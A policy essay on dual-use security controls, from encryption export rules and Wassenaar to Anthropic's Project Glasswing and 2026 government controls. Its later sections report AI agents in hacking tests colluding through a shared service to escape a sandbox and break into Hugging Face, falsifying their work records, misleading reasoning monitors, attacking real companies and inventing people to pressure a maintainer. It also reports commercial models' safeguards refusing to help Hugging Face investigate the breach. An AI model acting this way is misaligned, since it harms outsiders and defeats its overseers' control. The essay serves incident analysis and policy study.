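In January 2000 the government began to allow exports of mass-market encryption of any strength after a technical review, and let programmers publish source code online if they notified officials. The lawsuit was only one reason for the change. Online shops needed strong encryption, and American companies were losing sales. A 1999 survey by George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The controls were also easy to evade, because they did not cover printed books. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, printed its source code in books, took them abroad and scanned them.

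The controls partly worked, since weak encryption remained common abroad for most of the decade. But they also left a security weakness that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could make many browsers and websites fall back on the old export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break.

### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states to control exports of arms and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their export control list, after reports that European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The members defined intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

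The drafters tried to spare researchers by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They instead controlled the systems for creating, delivering and commanding it, and the technical information needed to develop it. But the control on technical information could still affect researchers. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router. To convince the company that the flaw is real, she writes an exploit and emails an explanation of how it works. Her email contains technical information needed to develop intrusion software, so she might need an export licence before sending it to the only people who can fix the flaw.

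The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the control in May 2015. Under the proposal, it would normally refuse licences for products that could exploit unknown flaws. Security companies and researchers sent in hundreds of comments, mostly hostile. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers discussed flaws with colleagues and vendors in many countries. HP stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty. The department abandoned its draft, and the United States renegotiated the control with the other members, bringing security specialists such as Katie Moussouris to the talks. In December 2017 the members exempted technical information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". An American rule took effect only in 2022.

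The amendment worked better than the original text because it described what people do with the information, while the original described the software, which is much the same for attackers and defenders. Neither text could make governments refuse to license spyware. Italy gave Hacking Team a licence covering dozens of countries and revoked it only in 2016, after a leak revealed the company's customers.

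### GPT-2 and responsible disclosure

OpenAI voluntarily restricted GPT-2 when it announced the model in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote fairly convincing prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published a version less than a tenth of the size. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

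OpenAI used the delay to study the risks with outside researchers. It reported no strong evidence of misuse, and it built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output. The lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was necessary, because the model may have been harmless anyway. OpenAI also couldn't have kept the ability to itself for long, since in August two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

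The comparison with disclosure was also imperfect. A researcher who withholds a software flaw is giving the vendor time to write a patch. OpenAI was giving websites, journalists and readers time to prepare for machine-written text, a problem they could not solve by installing a patch.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, examined this difference in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from published research, which helps both. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery themselves or cannot use it. Defenders gain a lot if they did not know about the danger and can find a remedy and get it to everyone who needs it.

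Whether publishing a security weakness reduces the number of organisations exposed to attack depends on how many of them then fix it. Suppose that 1,000 organisations share a weakness, and that attackers have a 30 per cent chance of discovering it if nobody publishes it. Secrecy then leaves an average of 300 organisations exposed. If publication tells every attacker but leads 90 per cent of the organisations to install a patch, only 100 remain exposed. If only 5 per cent apply a remedy, 950 remain exposed, which is worse than secrecy.

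Disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, because developers can patch them. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers could not assume the same about publishing their work, because some misuse of AI exploits people and institutions, which are harder to repair than software. They thought the field had adopted computer security's conclusions along with its concepts, and advised it to look at other sciences too. Their reason for caution applies less directly to a model that finds software flaws, since developers can patch those, though they may not be able to patch thousands at once.

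### How much risk does an open model add?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied threat modelling to open models, whose weights are published. They asked for evidence of *marginal risk*, the risk an open model adds beyond that from closed models, web searches and other existing tools. Their method is to name the threat, estimate the existing risk, list the defences already in place, look for evidence of added risk, judge how easily defenders could respond, and state any assumptions. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out some of these steps.

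Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases. They thought open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found a considerable marginal risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open image generators had made these much cheaper to produce.

Later models have made the first estimate out of date. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Publishing the weights of such a model in early 2026 would probably have given many attackers an ability they lacked. There was still little evidence of actual harm. In June a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) of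 only one confirmed case in which a criminal had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, though the witness inferred that states had been active too.

The estimate failed because the models changed, but the method remains useful for the new ones. However, it can understate the cumulative risk when developers release models in quick succession. If each of ten models adds 10 per cent to the risk that existed before it, each increase looks modest, but the total risk grows by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. An analyst therefore needs to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest competitor.

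### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The partners would look for flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic would scan open-source software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

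The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, that let a stranger crash any machine running it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The maintainers patched all of these flaws, which is good evidence that they were real.

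Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Its own work on open-source software produced more findings than volunteers could handle. Although outside security firms reproduced many of these findings before Anthropic passed them on, some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The table gives the totals from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard for the year to 2 November.

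| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the firms' review, so some may be false alarms. It normally publishes details 90 days after a discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. In the meantime, it publishes a hash of each finding. When the details come out, anyone can hash them to check that Anthropic has not altered them.

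This arrangement protects users of unpatched software, but outsiders must take much of the evidence on trust for months. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the data "fishy" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic accepted that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, but claimed that Mythos had a greater advantage in finding the subtlest ones and exploiting them. It cited Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. That is better evidence than a count of bugs because Anthropic did not run the test.

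Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, checked the published findings in September. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). He also found 202 fixed flaws in the public ledger, while the dashboard listed 421. The ledger may have lagged behind, but outsiders could not tell. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, only one of five reported flaws was a real vulnerability.

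The dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 in early September to 629 two months later, roughly 100 a month. At that rate, the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take nearly four years to fix. This estimate is pessimistic because some reports are mistaken and some maintainers fix flaws without telling anyone. Companies with paid engineers move faster. Microsoft fixed about 570 vulnerabilities in its July update and about 972 in September's, both records at the time, as Schneier noted.

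Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 new partners in June, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as water, power and healthcare that the first group had hardly covered. In October the company introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer automatic blocks on their work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, begun in February, lets people who verify their identity use its models for defensive work that the usual safeguards might block. These schemes follow the reasoning of the 2017 Wassenaar amendment, because they depend on who is asking and for what purpose. They also share a difficulty with it, since an approved user may lie about the purpose or lose control of the account.

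### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with the government. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check them and decide which patches are most urgent.

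The order's section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the order's approach to the Wassenaar Arrangement's treatment of dual-use technologies such as lasers, but noted that a voluntary scheme does not cover developers that decline to take part and that the order provided no new money. The law firm A&O Shearman found no criteria in the order for choosing trusted partners. The White House completed the testing framework by early August, according to PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026).

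Another part of the government turned to compulsion much sooner. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. This applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, had pointed out that the order's promise not to require licences did not mention export controls.

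The government was reacting to a report that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) responded with what amounts to a marginal-risk argument. It said the demonstration Anthropic had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It added that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. This argument is strong if Anthropic described the evidence correctly, but outsiders could not check because the government did not publish its evidence.

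The letter also extended export law in ways that surprised lawyers. The Commerce Department has often sent private letters to stop particular sales of chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified a more basic difficulty. A customer who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, but the model stays on the company's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the existing powers did not cover it.

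An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos, and about three weeks after the original letter it withdrew the controls on both models. According to Fox Business, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step. The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree, since a competitor had just lost its main product for two weeks.

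### Who should choose the defenders?

In *Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway, who worked on cyber policy for Presidents Bush and Obama, blamed the backlog of flaws on decades in which companies sold software first and secured it later. She called for a larger public effort in which governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency teams would coordinate disclosure and patching, and invest in automated repair before attackers caught up. Schneier (2026) posted her abstract in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, and some of his readers were unconvinced. One complained that she had not explained why defenders had 12 to 24 months. Another expected the number of findings to fall sharply once developers had fixed the old mistakes. Even if that is right, those mistakes still have to be fixed, and the patch figures support her emphasis on repair.

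The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, opposed giving the government the coordinating role. It cited the government's existing system for automatically exchanging warnings of attacks, which Congress supported with a 2015 law. Participation had fallen 65 per cent from its 2020 peak, and by 2024 only 18 federal and 87 other participants remained. One private platform supplied 89 per cent of the public collection. The group preferred Glasswing, in which companies use the model on their own code and fix the flaws they find without waiting for officials.

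This record is a good reason to doubt that a clearinghouse will attract useful information merely because it exists, but sharing warnings of attacks is a different job from coordinating patches. The volunteers who maintain open-source software already receive more reports than they can handle, and a central body could remove duplicates, check severity and pay for help. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports a clearinghouse for these reasons. A better objection is to the NSA's role, because the agency also uses software flaws for spying. It kept one Windows flaw to itself for years. Hackers obtained its exploit and published it in April 2017, and the next month criminals used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. A clearinghouse needs a rule that bars participating agencies from keeping the flaws it receives for their own use.

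Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, objected that individual AI companies decide, without public criteria, who gets early access to powerful models. No developer knows all the equipment that hospitals, power stations and telephone networks depend on, so each will overlook some of it. A developer may also give one bank an advantage over another. The employees proposed "Responsible Advanced Access", a set of published rules on who qualifies, what participants must do, the order in which they get access, who coordinates the process and what happens to those who break the rules. Comcast would benefit if network operators qualified, but the criticism is fair, because Glasswing's expansion in June filled gaps in water, power and communications left by the first selection. Published criteria would also help with the government's scheme, which so far combines private lists with classified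 tests.

### How far encryption is a precedent

The encryption dispute is most useful for understanding the letter of 12 June. Export law sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they are dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to comply exactly, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable while a hospital in Toronto could not. Bernstein complained that officials could delay publication without deadlines or adequate review, and the same complaint applies to the letter, which was private and gave no specific details. Both measures were aimed at foreign adversaries but made ordinary users less secure, by weakening browser encryption in the 1990s and by removing a defensive tool in 2026.

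Restrictions also lose their value as alternatives appear. American companies could cite hundreds of foreign encryption products. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months of June 2026. AEI's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Is a Warning* judged that competitors, states and criminals were almost certainly working on the same abilities.

A short delay can be more useful for AI than it was for encryption. Encrypting email does not break into anyone's computer, and people had nothing useful to do while they waited for strong encryption. Delaying attackers' access to a model like Mythos gives defenders time to find and fix particular flaws, and each patch still protects people after the delay ends. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders work, so a government that restricts a model without paying for repairs will waste much of it.

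A model that stays on its developer's computers is also much easier to restrict than PGP, an encryption program whose source code anyone could carry abroad in a book. Few outsiders ever have a copy of a leading model's weights, and the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts.

The free speech argument is weaker for the same reason. Bernstein wanted to publish something he had written, in a form that other programmers could read. A person who asks a hosted model to find flaws is using a service, and nobody can read a model's weights as an explanation of an idea. EFF can reply that people need good tools to express themselves and learn, and courts have not settled how the free speech argument applies to AI. A Harvard Law Review blog essay suggested that Anthropic might have relied on an exception in export law for widely disseminated software, though the exception would fit better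 if Anthropic had published the weights.

The encryption precedent applies much more strongly once a developer publishes a powerful model's weights. People abroad can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, so an export rule would mainly restrict those who obey it. Any restriction should come before publication, when officials can still ask what the model adds to existing tools and how many of the flaws it finds remain unpatched.

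## Would ordinary security practice have prevented the AI break-ins of 2026?

Several times in 2026, AI models attacked outsiders from inside their developers' own tests, where limits on who may use a model don't help. Ordinary security practice would almost certainly have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, because they began with an internet connection that should have been closed. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to judge, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble three times in the preceding weeks.

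### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment closed off from the internet, and switched off its usual safeguards to see their full ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied all of them with software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

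Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating, so hundreds of them attacked another company to look for information about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built this check.

OpenAI later published a timeline, which shows how much its staff knew before the attack.

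| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents could still use the same software service |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity, which they traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the software service | They took the service offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
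| 19 July | Another alert from the same kind of test | They stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

By the last of these dates, the agents had already run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

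### An open connection at Anthropic's evaluator

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). All three cases involved tests built by Irregular, an Israeli security company. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

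In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In each of four runs, the model recognised that the company was real and carried on. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security firm, and the model used passwords from that system to go further into the firm's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

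Anthropic at first dated the earliest incident to April. In September it reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Meta and Google also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular had overseen, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. OpenAI had one too, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said his company had fixed the problem in a day. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario. If so, one supplier's mistake exposed outsiders to four large developers' models, and each developer's security staff could have missed it because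 the faulty machines belonged to someone else.

### Which old safeguards would have worked?

Security engineers have long recommended that a sensitive machine block all outbound connections except approved ones. This rule would have prevented the Irregular cases. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and the models needed no special skill to use a connection that was already open.

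OpenAI blocked direct connections, but its agents needed to install software, so it gave them a service that could fetch software from outside. The agents used that service to get out. The flaw they used on 8 July was new, so OpenAI could not have patched it. But it could have avoided depending on the service by copying approved software in advance to a store with no outside connection, as organisations that handle secret information have done for decades. Some tests would have taken longer to prepare, and others might have become impossible, but the agents would not have had the route they used. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service from that environment.

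*Least privilege* is the rule that each person or program should have only the access its work requires. OpenAI broke it by giving many workloads one shared credential, which agents used in June on their way to administrator control. Yet following the rule would not have stopped the agents from messaging each other. METR points out that they could do so using only the permission they needed to install software. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to give each agent its own copy of the software store. This practice, usually called segmentation, is also well established, but few engineers would have seen a reason to apply it to a software store before agents had used one to pass messages.

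A simple independent check of the isolation would have protected Irregular's customers. Before the first run, someone could have tried to open a public website from a test machine. Neither company did so, presumably because each thought the other had set up the machine correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks its evaluators to verify the isolation before every test, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision first.

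Such a check might not have helped OpenAI, since a tester who tries known methods can miss an unknown flaw. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, said in SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* that tests can show that a system fails but can never certify that a model won't attempt something. But OpenAI's own agents had already carried out a test of this kind in June, when they took over the software service. If human testers had done the same, a security team would normally ask what else the testers might do with the service before letting them back in.

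Continuous logging failed in different ways at the two companies. OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms, but people decided to continue. Anthropic recorded everything that mattered, but for most of its tests it reviewed only a sample of the records, automatically and after the fact. Six of the 141,006 runs it first searched had led to break-ins. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4 per cent chance of including any of them, and Anthropic would have had to examine almost 40 per cent of the runs to have a 95 per cent chance. An alarm on the network would have been far more efficient, because a machine that is supposed to be offline should never contact an outside website.

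The agents also made some of the logs less reliable. Those at OpenAI studied how to falsify the records of their work, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Security teams commonly keep a separate record of what each computer actually ran, which would help expose such falsifications. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are easier to mislead. When Anthropic tried such monitors on its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning misled them into treating the internet it was attacking as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably.

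Having a separate organisation test a model makes the evaluation more credible, but in the Irregular cases it also left a gap between the two organisations. Penetration testers deal with this gap through a written agreement on what they may attack, when they must stop and whom they must tell. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were part of the exercise. The year before, Sinha and colleagues had found that published AI red teaming lacked this preparatory stage. In this respect, at least, critics were right that AI testers had left out part of an older practice, and the omission harmed others.

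Most of these precautions would not have prevented one of the incidents. In July Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. After failing to reach its simulated target, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The institute found that Mythos 5 often continued even when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test.

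Better isolation cannot solve this problem if the test needs the internet. Both the institute and Lahav have argued that controlled access to realistic online environments may be the best way to measure some models' hacking abilities. When a test has that access, someone has to watch it as it happens and be able to stop it.

### Negligence, or a new kind of adversary?

Critics of the companies can make a strong case from these facts. Rep. Casar's office, in the US House of Representatives, published a letter to Anthropic which pointed out that the company began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter said there was no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case strengthens that criticism because it was discovered some seven months late. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026)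 likewise stressed that OpenAI had missed warnings despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not. It recommended isolation, short-lived passwords and close monitoring of machine accounts.

OpenAI's on-call staff have some excuse for the advice they gave on 27 June. A hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alarm during one is less surprising than it would be elsewhere. The excuse is much weaker for the decision to resume on 7 July. By then, responders had found that agents controlled a service they were only supposed to download from, although OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

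The other reading is that the agents' abilities made old precautions inadequate. OpenAI called the attack the first known case of an automated "agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. Much of the danger comes from the number of agents and their ability to communicate. If each of 10,000 agents, working alone, has one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. That success frees only one agent if they are properly separated, but if they share a message board, it can tell the others how to get out, and they can soon follow. METR found that agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. Human criminals cooperate too, but several hundred rarely join an operation within a few days and work on it without rest.

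In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) approved of some of OpenAI's practical measures but thought the company underestimated what was new about the problem by considering it "mostly prosaic". OpenAI acknowledged that its models were misaligned but attributed the attack to a rare combination of circumstances. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the same test with the instructions and software that surround its public products. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but developers will keep testing models without those protections, because otherwise they can't measure what the models can do.

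Anthropic moved towards the second reading. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had trusted those statements too much. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task, and had been reckless about harm. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

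Negligence is still the better explanation of how Anthropic's models got out, and of why OpenAI's had a second chance to. It doesn't explain why the models attacked strangers once they were out. Most human testers who found an open connection by mistake would not break into an unrelated company, because they would expect to lose their jobs or go to prison, and many would think it wrong. People designing containment for human testers could rely on this restraint without writing it down. "Don't rely on intent, rely on controls," Diana Kelley of the security company Noma told SecureWorld, which is sound advice for now. Following it means developers need several independent controls where one might have been enough for a human employee.

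### The models that refused to help the victim

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first gave the records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that these safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

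The attacking agents had no such trouble, because OpenAI had switched off their safeguards for the test. Criminals may get the same result by running an open model or bypassing a closed model's safeguards. A safeguard based only on the text of a request will therefore sometimes hinder the victim more than the intruder. Removing it would be a poor answer, since anyone can claim to be investigating an attack. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards. Tiered access for verified security professionals would help, if they can arrange it before an emergency.

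Hugging Face drew the simpler lesson that a company should have a capable model ready on its own computers. Using a local model also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company. The episode is a point in favour of open weights, and any proposal to restrict them has to take it into account. However, GLM-5.2 was useful here for analysing an attack, which may need less skill than carrying one out. A small firm without suitable hardware would still depend on outside help.

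### From the Morris worm to breach notification

The need for outside help produced the first computer emergency response centre. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the internet. He seems to have intended an experiment, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and overwhelmed the machines it reached. By a common estimate, it infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. Programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it within a day or two, but many sites had disconnected to protect themselves and could not receive the instructions by email. People also had no agreed place to telephone.

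Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. This was CERT/CC, which later passed researchers' reports to software vendors. Victims could call the centre for help and learn what others had found. Other countries and companies set up their own teams, and in 1990 a group of these teams founded FIRST, an international forum for working together.

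The centre relied on voluntary reports, and companies often preferred to keep quiet. In April 2002 intruders entered a California state data centre and gained access to the payroll records of about 265,000 public employees, who heard about it only weeks later. California responded that September with a law requiring organisations to tell Californians when someone had probably obtained their unencrypted personal information. The law took effect in July 2003. In 2005 it led the data broker ChoicePoint to notify about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records, and the company then admitted that people elsewhere were affected too. Other states passed similar laws, and by 2018 all fifty had one.

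Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that breach notification laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 per cent. The laws also gave companies a reason to spend money on security and gave researchers figures that had not existed before. But a notice arrives after the theft, and many recipients can do little except watch their bank accounts.

Breach notification laws also fit the AI incidents badly. They generally put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which must first know about the intrusion. Two of Anthropic's victims didn't know until Anthropic told them. Only Anthropic had the evidence, and an ordinary breach law would not usually require the company behind an intruding model to report the intrusion. Criminal law doesn't easily fill the gap either. An appeal court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 because he had meant to enter the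 computers, even if he had not meant to damage them, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic meant their models to enter anyone else's computers.

### What AI incident rules required in 2026

Helen Toner, who directs the research centre CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, published *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Toner (2026) wrote that the public knew about the attack only because two companies had chosen to reveal it. She argued that no current policy for managing the risks of frontier models would have required the companies to tell even a government. She blamed a habit of regulating models when companies release them, while paying little attention to how companies use unreleased models internally.

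She was largely right about the United States, but her claim about Europe was too sweeping. The table lists the main rules on reporting incidents with the most capable models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
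| What developers must report | "Critical safety incidents" | Similar incidents | "Serious incidents" |
| Usual deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the code, 5 days for a serious cyber breach |
| Who receives the report | State Office of Emergency Services | State regulators | The Commission's AI Office |

California's definition covers loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury, which none of these break-ins did. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer could argue that the falsified records at OpenAI qualify, because the test was meant to provoke hacking and not deception, but another could reply that small falsifications in a test don't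 show a greater risk of catastrophe. California's law partly addresses Toner's complaint about internal use, because it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

New York's deadline is shorter, but its law did not yet apply, and lawmakers had amended it to resemble California's. The European rules come closest to covering the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights, but the code of practice expressly includes serious cyber breaches that involve a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. The main uncertainty is whether it covers an unreleased research model, like the one that carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a public product. If OpenAI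 was selling it in Europe, the company would have had difficulty arguing that the European rules were irrelevant. Neither the European rules nor California's law guarantees the public a copy of the report.

The events of July are the best argument for a clearer duty to disclose. OpenAI went public on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin its own search two days later. By 27 July, Anthropic was telling organisations about months-old intrusions they had not noticed. If OpenAI had said nothing, those organisations might never have learned that their passwords were in someone else's test records.

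A reporting rule should therefore cover any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems, even if no one can yet show serious harm. The developer should tell the victim at once and a regulator within days. A fuller account can wait, because early ones are often wrong. Anthropic's first reports, for example, were wrong about both the number of incidents and the models' behaviour. METR has proposed something similar for independent investigations, according to The Decoder. A narrow first inquiry would quickly establish the basic facts, and a longer one, lasting weeks or months, would examine whether training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

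The rule would also need a sensible threshold for reporting. Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, September 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. If a regulator received 20,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each, it would need more than twenty full-time staff just to read them. Existing public records are no substitute for these reports. The OECD's incident monitor lists the Anthropic case as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but it could hardly have done so before Anthropic disclosed it.

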